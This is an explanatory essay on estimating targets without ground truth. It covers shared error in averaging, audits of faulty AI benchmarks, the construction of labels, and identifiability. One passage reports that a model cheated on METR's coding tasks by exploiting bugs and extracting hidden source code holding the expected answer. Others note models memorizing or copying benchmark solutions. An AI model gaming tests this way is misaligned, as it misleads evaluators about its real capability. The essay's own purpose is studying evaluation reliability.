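# Ground-truth problems in machine learning: what to do when the truth cannot be observed

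## Why averaging many observations can leave the error in place

In machine learning, ground truth is the record of right answers that people use to score a model's output, such as the species a botanist wrote under a photograph or the diagnosis a pathologist confirmed. Many quantities have no such record. Nobody can directly measure what a person values, or whether an argument is sound when it is too long for its reader to check. A ground-truth problem is the problem of estimating such a quantity from sources that may all be wrong in the same way. Collecting more observations from the same sources makes the estimate steadier but no closer to the truth, and people easily mistake the steadiness for accuracy.

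The target is the quantity one wants to know, whether or not anyone can observe it. Ground truth, strictly, is a record of the target that people trust enough to score estimates against. A proxy is something observable that they use in place of the target. *Measurement and Fairness* (2019) treats even a person's height as a latent variable, meaning one that nobody observes directly, and treats readings from rulers and tape measures as proxies for it, each with its own error. These errors can correlate with a person's gender or race instead of varying at random, and then they push the readings for whole groups in one direction.

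### The Emperor of China

The best-known illustration, from the physicist E. T. Jaynes's *Probability Theory* (2003), also concerns height. Suppose that China has a billion people, that each of them knows the Emperor's height to within a metre either way, and that we average their guesses. The usual rule is that the error of an average shrinks with the square root of the number of observations, so four times as many guesses halve it. The square root of a billion is about 31,600, so by this rule the average should be within roughly 0.03 mm of the Emperor's true height, even though almost none of these people have ever seen him.

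The arithmetic is correct, but the square-root rule requires the guesses to be independent, and they aren't. People have talked about the Emperor for years and share folklore about him. If a farmer in one province guesses 1.90 m, a tall guess from a merchant in another province becomes more likely, even though the two have never met. Jaynes distinguishes causal independence, where neither answer influences the other, from logical independence, where knowing one answer doesn't help predict the other. The rule requires logical independence. Because the guesses share the same folklore, their average is a good estimate of the height people commonly imagine but provides almost no information about the Emperor's actual height.

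The blogger afiodorov, in *Causality, wisdom of the crowd and scary thoughts*, quotes this passage to criticize orthodox statistics, which supposedly must treat the guesses of two people who never communicated as independent. The criticism seems unfair. An orthodox statistician can treat the folklore as a fixed bias, with the guesses scattered independently around the wrong centre. The square-root rule then correctly describes how fast the average approaches that centre, and both camps reach the same conclusion about the survey.

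Averaging would fail even if no stories about the Emperor circulated. People would base their guesses on the height of men in general, and the average would settle on the height of a typical man. Every guess would include the same error, which is the difference between the Emperor's height and the typical man's.

JCGM, the international committee that maintains the standard vocabulary of measurement, defines random error as the component of measurement error that varies unpredictably when a measurement is repeated, and systematic error as the component that stays constant or varies predictably. In a survey of many people, systematic error can be read as the error the observations share, which averaging leaves in place. Random error is measured from the average that infinitely many repetitions would give, and systematic error from a true value, or from a standard good enough to serve as one.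 Repetition alone can therefore improve an estimate of that average, but it can't show how far the average is from the true value. The US Epidemiology and Genomics Research Program warns nutrition researchers in *Types of Measurement Error* that repeating a questionnaire does not reduce the error when people's reports of what they eat consistently miss the true value in one direction.

In *Judging Books by Their Covers*, a reprinted chapter of his memoirs, Richard Feynman (1999) tells the story of the Emperor's nose because he had seen the same mistake made. In 1964 he sat on the commission that advised California on school textbooks. Its members usually gave copies to teachers and administrators and averaged their ratings. One publisher missed the deadline and sent a book with covers and blank pages. Six of the ten members had a rating for it anyway, and its average was slightly higher than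 those of the two finished books in the same set. Feynman guessed that busy readers had put down a number, assuming that plenty of others were reading carefully. The other members had also attended sessions at which publishers explained their books, which Feynman had refused to do. More raters of the same sort would have given a more precise average for a blank book. The blank pages, which could be checked independently of the ratings, showed that the ratings were unreliable.

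### Where the gain stops

A short formula shows how much averaging can achieve. Write *h* for the Emperor's true height and split each guess into parts:

guess of person *i* = *h* + *b* + *eᵢ*

Here *b* is the error that all the guesses share, and *eᵢ* is the error peculiar to person *i*, which is zero on average, has standard deviation σ, and has no connection with anyone else's. Now average *N* guesses. Both *h* and *b* come through unchanged, because every guess contains them. The personal errors partly cancel, and their average has variance σ²/*N*. The error of the average is therefore *b* plus a random remainder. Squaring that sum gives *b*², the square of the remainder, and a cross term whose expected value is zero, so that

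mean squared error = *b*² + σ²/*N*

Suppose the folklore overstates the Emperor's height by 5 cm, and let σ be 1 metre, as in Jaynes's example. Then *b*² is 25 cm² and σ² is 10,000 cm². The last column gives the square root of the total, in centimetres.

| Guesses (*N*) | Shared part, *b*² (cm²) | Random part, σ²/*N* (cm²) | Mean squared error (cm²) | Typical error (cm) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 25 | 100 | 125 | 11.2 |
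| 10,000 | 25 | 1 | 26 | 5.1 |
| 1,000,000,000 | 25 | 0.00001 | 25.00001 | 5.000001 |

The two parts are equal at *N* = σ²/*b*², which here is 400 guesses, and the typical error is then about 7 cm. Asking more people is worthwhile up to that point and for some way beyond it. It is hardly worthwhile after 10,000, because the remaining 999,990,000 guesses reduce the typical error by about one millimetre.

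The surveyor would have no warning of this. Statisticians normally compute a margin of error from the spread of the observations, and *b* does not change the spread because it shifts every guess by the same amount. With a billion guesses, the computed standard error is 0.03 mm, while the actual error is 50 mm, about 1,600 times as large.

Averaging runs into the same limit when people can see what they are judging, though the remaining error is smaller. In *Human biases in body measurement estimation*, Martynov et al. (2020) collected 45 guesses per image of people's height and weight. The confidence interval around the mean error had become very small after about 30 guesses. Yet they judged the raw estimates too inaccurate for any practical use, and taking the median instead of the mean made only a marginal difference. This fits the formula above if averaging had removed nearly all the random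 error and left the shared error.

The most famous success of averaging, by contrast, is a contest to guess the dressed weight of an ox, whose results Francis Galton published in 1907. He could measure the crowd's error because the ox had been weighed. *Revisiting Francis Galton's Forecasting Competition* (2014) went back to his working papers and corrected some slips in the printed figures. The median of the 787 entries was 1,208 lb and the ox weighed 1,197 lb, an error of 11 lb, or less than one per cent. Unlike the Emperor's subjects, the entrants could see what they were judging, but they still seem to have shared a small error. In the ranked list, the true weight matched the 353rd entry. If the crowd had no tendency to guess too high or too low, it should have fallen near the 394th, give or take about 14 places (half the square root of 787), but it was 41 places away. A larger crowd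 of the same kind would therefore probably have settled a few pounds too high as well.

### The principle

When the errors in a dataset share a cause, no processing of that data alone can reveal the shared error. Comparing the data with a source whose errors have a different cause can reveal it.

A billion guesses that centre on 180 cm fit two cases equally well: the Emperor is 175 cm tall and folklore makes him 5 cm too tall, or he is 185 cm tall and folklore makes him 5 cm too short. The guesses determine the sum *h* + *b* of his true height and the folklore's error, but not how to divide it between the two (the formal proof belongs with the tests for whether a target is recoverable). Taking the median, discarding the wildest guesses or giving more weight to people who sound sure does not help. A neural network trained on the guesses would reproduce the folklore very well. According to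 the agronomy pages of Iowa State University, one needs some knowledge of what the true value should be to observe a pattern in one's errors. With that knowledge, the remedy is often simple, because one can subtract a known systematic error.

Suppose one tailor now measures the Emperor, with a typical error of 2 cm that does not come from folklore. The difference between the tailor's figure and the survey average gives an estimate of *b*, good to about 2 cm, which the billion guesses could not provide. The standard way to combine the two figures is to weight each by the inverse of its variance, so the result depends on the error assumed for the survey. A statistician who believed the guesses were independent would put the survey's error at 0.03 mm and give the tailor about one part in 400,000 of the weight, effectively discarding the only real measurement. A statistician who allowed for a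 shared error of about 5 cm, in an unknown direction, would use a variance of 25 cm² for the survey and 4 cm² for the tailor. The tailor's figure would then get 86 per cent of the weight, and the typical error of the combined figure would fall to about 1.9 cm. The 5 cm has to be estimated from something other than the guesses.

Information like the tailor's provides independent access, meaning a source of information about the target whose errors do not come from the same cause as those of the sources already in use. Adding different people does not guarantee independent access. A tailor who took the Emperor's height from a popular ballad, for example, would not provide it. The French mathematician Antoine Augustin Cournot, in *Exposition of the Theory of Chances and Probabilities* (English translation 2019), considered a calculation by A that B then checks, where each goes wrong one time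 in twenty. If their errors are independent, the chance that both are wrong is 1 in 400. The chance may be lower if B takes extra care because there is already a result to check. It can be higher if both used the same faulty method or looked up their figures in the same misprinted tables. In the extreme case, where every mistake comes from the tables, both are wrong together one time in twenty and B's check adds nothing.

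### Two claims that go too far

Some readers take all this to mean that more data never helps. The table shows otherwise: going from 100 guesses to 10,000 more than halves the typical error. When random error dominates, a larger sample is the right purchase. More data can also answer a different question from the one that the shared error spoils. If folklore adds 5 cm to the Emperor and the same 5 cm to his brother, then subtracting one average from the other removes it, and a large enough survey will find the difference between the two men as finely as one likes. It will still be 5 cm out on each of them. (That the folklore treats both alike is an assumption, and the answers cannot confirm it.)

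*Eliciting Thinking Hierarchy without a Prior* (2021) is good evidence that one can learn something without labels, meaning answers that somebody has marked as correct. The researchers put questions to a crowd, including some on which the most popular answer was wrong because many people made the same mistake. One was the Monty Hall problem, a puzzle about a prize behind one of three doors. After the host has opened a losing door, a player who switches wins two times in three, but the popular answer is one in two. The method ranked errors like this one below better answers, without being given the correct answers or any prior ranking. Another question asked whether Li Shimin, an emperor of the Tang dynasty, was older or younger than 50 when he took the throne, and then asked how old he was. The method ranked the correct answer, 28, first, followed by 27, 30, 35, 40 and 50, so the answers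 that the mention of 50 had apparently pulled upwards came last.

This is consistent with the principle, although it looks like a counterexample. The mistakes were common, but some respondents knew Li Shimin's age or had worked the puzzle out, so the crowd's answers included correct ones, and the difficulty was identifying them. The method does this by assuming how more and less sophisticated answers are related, and that assumption is information from outside the answers. Where the assumption is wrong, the ranking can be wrong too. Among people who have never seen the Emperor, there is no better-informed minority to find, whatever one assumes about levels of thinking.

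Much therefore depends on the details of the case, and anyone who must produce or judge an estimate without ground truth does best to work through the questions in a fixed order. The first step is to define the target precisely enough to tell how far the available labels record it and how far they are a proxy for it. The second is to ask whether unlimited data of the same kind, with assumptions one is willing to write down, would determine the target. If not, a larger sample will not fix the estimate, and the third step is to find the size of the error that will remain, *b*. One needs that figure to judge how much a second source, a few expensive true labels or a defensible assumption would help. The same order applies to learning what people value from behaviour that mixes their aims with their mistakes, and to checking AI systems' work on tasks that the checkers could not have done themselves.

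## Stating the target and checking the labels that stand for it

Before relying on a set of labels, it helps to write down the target, what the labels record, and how the two could differ. People most often misstate what the labels record, because they copy it from the dataset's name instead of checking what the labellers did.

In 2020, a team from Google, Stanford and Amazon built GoEmotions, a set of 58,000 Reddit comments tagged with emotions. In *When is the 'ground truth' not quite the whole truth?*, Kucharski discusses one of these comments: "Good because I've been waiting since September!" Five people tagged it from a list of 28 categories, and no two chose the same set of emotions. The researchers kept any emotion that at least two annotators had chosen, so the official label is "approval", which only two of the five had picked.

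Suppose the target is what the writer felt. The labels record which emotions at least two strangers picked from a fixed list. These could differ from what the writer felt because the strangers don't know what the writer was waiting for, or because similar words such as "joy" and "excitement" split the vote. The researchers' own model matched the official labels better than 87 per cent of the annotators did. According to Kucharski, the model at best learned the researchers' rule for combining the answers, so the result doesn't show that it reads feelings better than most people.

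### Four kinds of target

How far one can check a label depends on whether anyone can ever observe the target, and at what price.

Some targets can be observed, but only with difficulty. *The No. 1 Question to Ask When Evaluating AI Tools* (Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina, 2023) points out that a biopsy can settle whether a lump is malignant, but that most patients never have one. Those who do usually had a suspicious scan first, so the best labels come from an unusual group of patients.

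Other targets can be observed later. Anyone can score a forecast of Saturday's rain on Sunday. Waiting is sometimes the only difficulty, but acting on a forecast can also change the outcome. If a hospital gives extra care to the patients whom a model marks as high-risk, some of them will recover because of it, and the model will look wrong about them. Lebovitz and her co-authors give an example from hiring, where developers commonly count candidates as good if they passed every interview. Performance over several years in the job would be closer to what the employer wants, but the employer has to wait years to observe it and can never observe it for the people it turned away.

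A third group of targets nobody observes directly. The edge of a brain tumour on an MRI scan is one. Radiologists have several methods of drawing it, the methods give inconsistent results, and further tests do little to settle the matter. (Whether human values belong here, or whether there is no fact to find, is a question for the discussion of value learning.)

Finally, a procedure can define the target. LIBOR, an interest rate that lenders once used to price loans, was an average of estimates that banks submitted. Whatever the prescribed calculation produced was LIBOR, so a trader trying to predict it had a perfect record to score against. For someone who wanted to know what banks really paid to borrow, the same number was only a proxy, and a poor one, because several banks submitted false figures and were later fined for it. The target therefore has to be stated before anyone can judge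 whether a label is ground truth or a proxy.

### How often accepted ground truth proved wrong

A benchmark is a set of problems, with answers or tests, that people use to score AI systems. Audits in 2026 found a large share of faulty items in three of the best-known programming and mathematics benchmarks, even though answers in these fields should be easy to check. A program, for example, either works or doesn't.

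SWE-bench Verified contains 500 programming tasks from open-source projects. A model reads the description of a problem and changes the code, and hidden tests accept or reject the change. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reports a review of 138 tasks that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked every fault they reported. The review found serious faults in 59.4 per cent of the 138 tasks. In 35.5 per cent, the tests enforced details that a correct solution need not share. For example, one test imported a function called `get_annotation`, which the task description never mentions, so a working solution that gave the function any other name failed. In another 18.8 per cent, the tests covered features outside the description.

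Memorization, by contrast, raised the score. Every model that OpenAI probed could reproduce the original fix, or exact details of the description, for some tasks, which means those tasks were in its training data. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter that the description left out, and the model recalled it from the software's release notes. Because faulty tests were lowering the score at the same time, nobody could tell the net effect from the score.

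OpenAI advised developers to switch to SWE-bench Pro, then withdrew the advice in July in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter examined the instructions, tests and models' attempts for the 731 public tasks and flagged 286. AI agents investigated these, with a researcher making the final judgement, and counted 200 as broken. Engineers working in parallel, five to a task, counted 249. OpenAI's overall estimate is that about 30 per cent of the benchmark is broken. The best models had been passing 80.3 per cent of the tasks when only about 70 per cent were sound, so at least one task in ten must have been both broken and passed. Weak tests that let incomplete fixes through would explain some of this. Copying may explain more. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the testing firm Artificial Analysis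 had already dropped the benchmark because some models took solutions from the projects' records of past changes.

FrontierMath is a benchmark of very hard problems that expert mathematicians wrote and vetted. In May, Epoch AI, the research institute that runs it, reported on its page *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and promised a thorough human review. Epoch released the corrected set on 12 June. According to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026), 42 per cent of the 350 problems had errors; Epoch corrected 135 and removed 12.

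These percentages measure different things. The auditors of SWE-bench Verified chose tasks that a good model kept failing, so their figure of 59.4 per cent is weak evidence about the other 362 tasks. The faulty tasks make up at least 16 per cent of the benchmark. An audit of failures also can't find tasks that models passed when they should have failed. Estimating the error rate of a whole benchmark requires a random sample. *SALUS* (2026) took one from BIRD, a benchmark in which models turn questions into database queries, checked 200 tasks by hand and found errors in 68. The benchmark's maintainers changed only 21 of those 68 in their own update of November 2025.

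| Benchmark | How the auditors chose items | Faulty among those checked | Faulty in the whole set |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 138 of 500, often failed by o3 | 59.4% | at least 16% |
| SWE-bench Pro | 286 of 731, flagged by a filter | 70% (agents), 87% (engineers) | about 30% |
| FrontierMath | review of the full set of 350 | 42% | 42% |
| BIRD | random 200 of 1,534 | 34% | roughly 28–40% |

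Careful reviewers had already checked several of these sets. To make SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI had three experts review each of 1,699 tasks and kept 500, but those 500 still included many faulty tasks. The later auditors could examine serious attempts by strong models, which the original reviewers mostly lacked. When tests reject a correct program, that is evidence of a fault in the tests, and it doesn't depend on the judgment of the person who wrote them.

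Some faults can be found without outside evidence. *RuleArena Tax*, a benchmark of tax calculations, gives models a rule that a certain amount cannot fall below zero, but the program that generated its final answers left the rule out. When *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (2026) restored it, 27 of 300 reference answers changed. In a benchmark on protecting property from creditors, the same paper found a final reference amount larger than the stated maximum. As the paper notes, this proves a conflict without showing which figure is legally correct, and consistency checks usually have this limit.

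A failed item can therefore have several causes. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) sorts apparent failures into three groups, of which only the first counts against the model: the model was wrong, the grader rejected a right answer (often because it was in an equivalent mathematical form), or the problem or its reference solution was defective.

There is also a kind of trouble that no amount of correcting answers would fix. METR, which tests AI systems independently, estimates the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, that a model completes half the time. Its suite, as Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains, has over 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol often got through them by exploiting bugs or by methods the task ruled out. On one task, it extracted hidden source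 code that spelled out the expected answer. METR (2026) therefore calculated the figure three ways:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated task length | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | beyond the suite's reliable range |

METR does not regard any of the three estimates as a robust measurement. Part of the problem is a shortage of data, because leaving out the cheating attempts leaves several of the longest tasks with no results. More tasks would help with that, but evaluators would still have to decide whether the target is the work a model can do within the rules or the work it can get a checker to accept. The estimate changes more than twentyfold depending on that choice.

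### Whether people find ground truth or make it

Florian Jaton, who spent 30 months embedded with AI teams, argues in *Ground Truths Are Human Constructions* (Issues in Science and Technology) that teams deliberately construct ground-truth datasets, which are therefore limited, arbitrary and shaped by the people who made them.

For *Is AI Ground Truth Really True?* (2021), Lebovitz, Levina and Lifshitz-Assaf spent 11 months watching managers at a US hospital assess five AI tools for radiology. All five had high reported accuracy, but none met expectations in the hospital's own trials. The managers had to create some of the ground truth for these trials themselves. For a tool that estimates a child's skeletal age from a hand X-ray, they averaged the opinions of two senior radiologists. For one that sorts chest X-rays by urgency, they reclassified an enlarged heart from "abnormal" to "normal",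 which changed which cases the tool was supposed to prioritize.

In those trials, the hospital scored the tools mostly against its own experts' opinions, though it used biopsy results or a three-month follow-up for some of the breast cases. Poor scores therefore mainly show that the tools disagreed with these particular radiologists, which doesn't prove that the tools were wrong. The brain tumour tool is an exception. One manager complained that its outline included half the scalp, which is wrong by any method of drawing a tumour's edge.

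In *Truth Is a Lie*, Aroyo and Welty (2015) take the argument about construction furthest, objecting to the usual practice of treating disagreement among annotators as a defect. They had annotators read sentences from medical texts and mark how two highlighted terms were related, for instance whether a drug treats or causes a disease. Every annotator agreed that a sentence calling antibiotics the first treatment for typhus expressed "treats". The annotators split on another sentence, which said that DDT was used against the insects that carry typhus while antibiotics were scarce. The second sentence is vaguer, and a majority vote would hide that.

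Their method keeps all the votes. The score of a relation for a sentence is its number of votes divided by the square root of the sum of the squared votes for every relation. If all 13 readers choose the same relation, it scores 1. If 16 readers divide equally between two relations, each scores 8/√128, or about 0.71. A model then learns less from the unclear sentences and loses less for getting them wrong. About 15 readers per sentence were enough for the pattern of votes to settle in their experiments. (Other statistical models of annotator error assume one right answer behind the votes and belong with the methods for using agreement.)

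Aroyo and Welty also found that stricter guidelines removed disagreement without improving quality, because annotators had to make choices they didn't believe in. The guidelines had replaced random errors with shared ones, so the labels looked cleaner but averaging them could no longer reduce the error.

In the comparison with lay readers, the experts agreed among themselves on only 30 per cent of the sentences, and overall they were about as accurate as the crowd. But they tended to mark relations they knew to be true even where the sentence did not express them. For example, one sentence mentioned a physician who identified "the relationship between" haemophilia and a joint disease, and the experts marked it as "causes". That label is medically correct but wrong for the sentence, because the experts had a different target in mind and were labelling what is true in medicine.

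Disagreement among annotators is good data when the target is how people read a sentence, but it is weaker evidence when the target is something they could all be wrong about. Aroyo and Welty therefore go too far when they conclude that, outside mathematics, truth is entirely relative. The breast cancer tool that Lebovitz and colleagues describe in their 2023 article beat every radiologist in its developers' test, but the developers had taken their labels from a panel of radiologists who each looked at a single mammogram. Their 2021 study cites a figure of up to 12 per cent for the breast cancers that US radiologists miss at the first mammogram. If a cancer is invisible on the image, the panel will call it benign, and a tool that does the same will be marked correct. Keeping each panellist's separate vote would not help the patient much. The label is a construction, but it is also wrong about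 the tumour, as a biopsy or a few years would show.

### How physicists checked thermometers without a true temperature

That reply relies on an outcome that somebody can eventually observe. Even without one, it can be possible to do better than pick a convention. The philosopher Hasok Chang's *Inventing Temperature* (2004) describes how scientists did so for temperature. The difficulty was that showing that mercury expands evenly as it gets hotter requires plotting its length against temperature, which takes a thermometer that scientists already trust.

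People first judged temperature by touch. Early instruments, called thermoscopes, were tubes without numbers in which air or a liquid expanded with warmth. Their makers trusted them at first because they broadly agreed with touch, but people later used them to correct it. If someone holds one hand in hot water and the other in cold, then puts both into a lukewarm bowl, the bowl feels cool to one hand and warm to the other. A thermoscope in the bowl settles at a single level, because its response does not depend on where the observer's hands have just been.

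A numbered temperature scale needed fixed points, meaning events that always happen at the same temperature. Early proposals included the melting of butter. Thermoscopes helped show which events qualified, because the liquid did not return to the same mark for the bad ones. Even boiling water was less steady than people had assumed. Its boiling temperature varied with air pressure, and water with little dissolved air could get well past its usual boiling point before it boiled. In 1777 a Royal Society committee recommended placing the thermometer in the steam instead.

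Fixed points did not settle how to measure the temperatures between them. With the same marks for 0 and 100, an alcohol thermometer reads about 44 when a mercury one reads 50, and a water thermometer reads about 26. At most one can be right, and the readings alone do not show which. In the 1770s the Genevan scientist Jean-André De Luc tested thermometers against a physical regularity from outside them, by mixing measured amounts of hot and cold water. Equal parts at 0 and 100 should give 50, and mercury came closest. Critics rightly objected that this calculation assumes water needs the same amount of heat for every degree.

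Henri Victor Regnault, working in France in the 1840s, tried to do without such assumptions. He required only that thermometers of one type agree with one another when he varied how he built them. Mercury thermometers made of different kinds of glass diverged by several degrees at high temperatures, while air thermometers agreed closely even when he filled them to different pressures. Varying the construction exposed errors that came from the glass. This test could rule out mercury as a standard, but it could not prove that air thermometers were right, because they might all share an error that comes from air, just as all the guesses about the Emperor share the folklore.

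William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, used theory to deal with that possibility. He defined temperature through the heat and work of an ideal engine, so the definition did not depend on any particular substance. In the 1850s he and James Joule forced gases through a porous plug and measured the small change in temperature. They could then calculate how far a real gas departs from an ideal one and correct the air thermometer. They could measure the change with ordinary thermometers without circularity being a serious problem, because the correction was small and a slight error in measuring it hardly mattered.

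Chang calls this process epistemic iteration: people use an imperfect standard to build a better one, which they then use to correct the first. The history is encouraging, but temperature may be a favourable case because it has lawful connections with many things that can be measured separately, such as volume, pressure and work. The edge of a brain tumour has fewer such connections. Researchers could still test which way of drawing the edge best predicts where the tumour grows by the next scan, and a method that did well would deserve some trust that a vote among radiologists can't justify.

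### Signs that a label has drifted from its target

There are often signs of bad labels before an audit. One is that systems keep failing on the same few items while improving on the others. The best score on SWE-bench Verified rose only from 74.9 to 80.9 per cent in six months, which led OpenAI to ask whether the models or the dataset caused the remaining failures. The remaining items may simply be hard, so some of them are worth reading. When several strong solvers reach the same "wrong" answer by different routes, the answer key is the first thing to check.

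Good results can be just as suspicious as bad ones. If a model passes a test whose requirements appear nowhere in the question, it has got them from somewhere else. If a score jumps when a scoring rule is changed, as METR's did, that suggests the target isn't fully defined. A rise in agreement between annotators right after the guidelines get longer is also a reason for doubt.

A model that scores well on one team's labels may also do poorly on labels that other people made. The GoEmotions model did poorly on other emotion datasets until it was trained further on labels from each of them. This could be partly due to differences in the text, but it would also be expected if the model had learned one team's labelling rule.

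Labels can also go out of date. Aroyo and Welty suggest that annotators reading a sentence about Osama bin Laden supporting fighters against Soviet forces in Afghanistan would have labeled him a hero in the 1990s and a terrorist after 2001. A cheap precaution is to have new annotators label a small fixed sample every year or so, without seeing the old labels, and to review the items whose labels have changed.

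## Testing whether the target can be recovered at all

Suppose a hospital has a model that classifies scans of lumps as malignant or benign. It has run the model on 1,000 patients, none of whom has had a biopsy, and wants to know how often the classifications are correct. Its files contain the scans, the classifications, and the model's confidence in each one.

In one possible world, all 1,000 of the model's answers are correct. In another, biopsies would contradict 100 of them, so its accuracy is 90 per cent. The files could be the same in both worlds, because the model works from the scan, and a benign lump and a malignant one can look alike on a scan. Any method of estimating accuracy from the files must therefore give the same figure, *v*, in both. If *v* is between 90 and 100, its error is 100 − *v* points in the first world and *v* − 90 in the second. These errors add up to 10, so at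 least one is 5 or more. A figure outside that range does worse. Answering 95 guarantees an error of exactly 5 points, and no method can guarantee less. Another million scans wouldn't help, because the same two worlds would be possible for them too.

The two-worlds test works for any target. It involves describing two worlds that differ in the target but would produce identical data. If both are possible, every estimator errs by at least half the difference between the two target values in at least one of them. For example, the same guesses could arise whether the Emperor is 175 cm or 185 cm tall, so no analysis of the guesses can guarantee an error below 5 cm.

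To look for a second world, it usually helps to change the target and then ask what change in the sources' errors would leave the data the same. Deciding whether the resulting world is believable is harder. The guesses would also fit a world in which folklore adds 60 cm to people's estimates of the Emperor's height, but few people would take that world seriously. One believable pair of worlds shows that the data can't determine the target, but failing to find a pair doesn't show that they can, since the search may have been poor.

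### When the two worlds differ slightly

The data need not be exactly the same for the argument to work. *Sample complexity of weak-signal latent-variable models* (2026) describes a standard version, Le Cam's two-point method, in which one looks for two well-separated values of the target whose data are nearly indistinguishable. Lecture notes from Carnegie Mellon University give the formula. If each world is equally likely beforehand, the smallest chance of picking the wrong one is

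½ × (1 − TV)

where TV, the total variation distance, is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two worlds give to any event. It is 0 when the data have the same distribution in both worlds, and the best test is then a coin toss. It is 1 when a dataset that can occur in one world can never occur in the other.

Suppose the hospital now biopsies *m* patients chosen at random. In the first world, every biopsy confirms the model's answer. In the second, each biopsy confirms it with probability 0.9, so all *m* do with probability about 0.9 to the power *m*. The distance between the worlds is 1 minus that probability.

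| Biopsies | Distance between the worlds | Smallest chance of picking the wrong world |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50% |
| 10 | 0.65 | 17% |
| 44 | 0.99 | 0.5% |

The distribution of biopsy results differs between the two worlds, so the distance grows with each result, and forty-four biopsies are enough to tell the worlds apart. Scans without biopsies have the same distribution in both worlds, so the distance stays at zero however many the hospital collects.

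### Why processing cannot add information

Often the data tell us something about the target but not everything, and it is useful to measure how much. Information theory starts from entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. A yes/no question whose answers are equally likely has an entropy of 1 bit. The mutual information between a target *T* and data *D* is the amount by which seeing the data reduces uncertainty about the target, on average:

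I(*T*; *D*) = H(*T*) − H(*T* | *D*)

Here H(*T*) is the entropy of the target beforehand and H(*T* | *D*) is the entropy that remains once someone has seen the data.

A balanced yes/no target has 1 bit of entropy. If a sensor is right about it 80 per cent of the time, the odds after a reading are 80 to 20, and the remaining entropy is −0.8 log₂ 0.8 − 0.2 log₂ 0.2, or 0.722 bits. The reading therefore carries 1 − 0.722 = 0.278 bits of information about the target.

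The data processing inequality concerns a chain, target → data → estimate, in which the estimate *E* depends on the target only through the data. For any such chain,

I(*T*; *E*) ≤ I(*T*; *D*)

An estimate calculated from data cannot contain more information about the target than the data did. A majority vote among a thousand copies of the sensor's reading is still right 80 per cent of the time and still carries 0.278 bits. Additional readings do add information if their errors are independent. With three such readings, the majority is right 89.6 per cent of the time, since the probability that all three are right is 0.512 and the probability that exactly two are right is 0.384.

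The majority vote also shows how processing loses information. The three readings carry 0.594 bits, but the vote carries only 0.518 because it discards whether the sensors were unanimous. A unanimous verdict is right 98.5 per cent of the time, while a split one is right only 80 per cent, no better than a single sensor. A better method can therefore improve on a poor one without new data if the poor one discarded useful information. The inequality limits what any method can recover from the data, but existing methods may fall well short of that limit.

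In the Emperor example, the chain is height → folklore → guesses → average. If people's guesses depend on his height only through the folklore, even a billion guesses contain no more information about his height than the folklore does. The tailor's measurement can add information because it isn't part of this chain.

Low mutual information also limits accuracy directly. Under Fano's inequality, which is included in the Carnegie Mellon notes, the chance of a wrong answer among *M* equally likely options is at least 1 − (I + 1)/log₂ *M*, where I is the mutual information in bits. If a target has 1,024 equally likely values and the data carry 3 bits of information about it, every method is wrong at least 60 per cent of the time.

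### When the data leave a range

Economists call a target identifiable if unlimited data of the given kind, together with the stated assumptions, would determine it uniquely. This means that if two worlds allowed by the assumptions have different targets, their data distributions must also differ. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, traces the idea to the economist Tjalling Koopmans, who in 1949 separated it from sampling error. Koopmans imagined a researcher who knows the exact probability distribution of the observations, which no finite sample reveals, and asked what that researcher still could not work out.

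Finding two possible worlds that produce the same data but have different values of the target is enough to disprove identifiability, but proving it requires deriving the target from the data. For example, if folklore biases estimates of the Emperor's height and his brother's by the same amount, subtracting one estimate from the other recovers the difference between their heights, but neither man's own height is identifiable.

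Data that can't determine a target's exact value may still rule out many values. Manski calls a target partially identified when the data and assumptions confine it to a range that is narrower than everything logically possible but wider than a point. *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020) describes this range as the set of observationally equivalent values, meaning those that would have produced the same data. By Manski's account, researchers for most of the twentieth century treated identification as all or nothing, and either made whatever assumptions would yield a single number or gave up.

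Missing outcomes are the simplest case. Suppose 40 per cent of the hospital's patients have had a biopsy, and the model was right about 90 per cent of them, or 36 per cent of all patients. Nobody knows whether it was right about the 60 per cent without a biopsy. Its overall accuracy could be as low as 36 per cent, if it was wrong about all of them, or as high as 96 per cent, if it was right about all of them. The width of this range equals the share of patients without a biopsy, so a larger hospital with the same share would have an equally wide range. With no biopsies, the range runs from 0 to 100 per cent.

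### What an assumption adds

An assumption narrows the range by ruling out some of the worlds.

| Assumption about patients without a biopsy | Model's accuracy over all patients |
|---|---|
| None | 36–96% |
| The model does no worse on them than a coin toss | 66–96% |
| The model does at least as well on them as on the others | 90–96% |
| The model does exactly as well on them as on the others | 90% |

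The data are the same in every row. More biopsy results of the same kind couldn't show which row to believe, because the assumptions are about the patients who don't get biopsies. The third assumption could be wrong, even though doctors mostly order biopsies after a suspicious scan and the remaining patients may be the easy cases. A cancer that is invisible on the scan won't prompt the doctor to order a biopsy or cause the model to answer "malignant", so the model's worst mistakes could be among the patients without biopsies.

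The last row follows from the common assumption that the missing results are "missing at random", meaning that whether a result is missing has nothing to do with what it would have been. Manski thinks this is rarely credible unless chance decided which results went missing, as in an ideal randomized experiment. If the hospital had chosen patients for biopsy by lottery, it would have good reason to use the last row. Manski (2003) sums up the trade-off as the Law of Decreasing Credibility, which says that stronger assumptions make a conclusion less credible.

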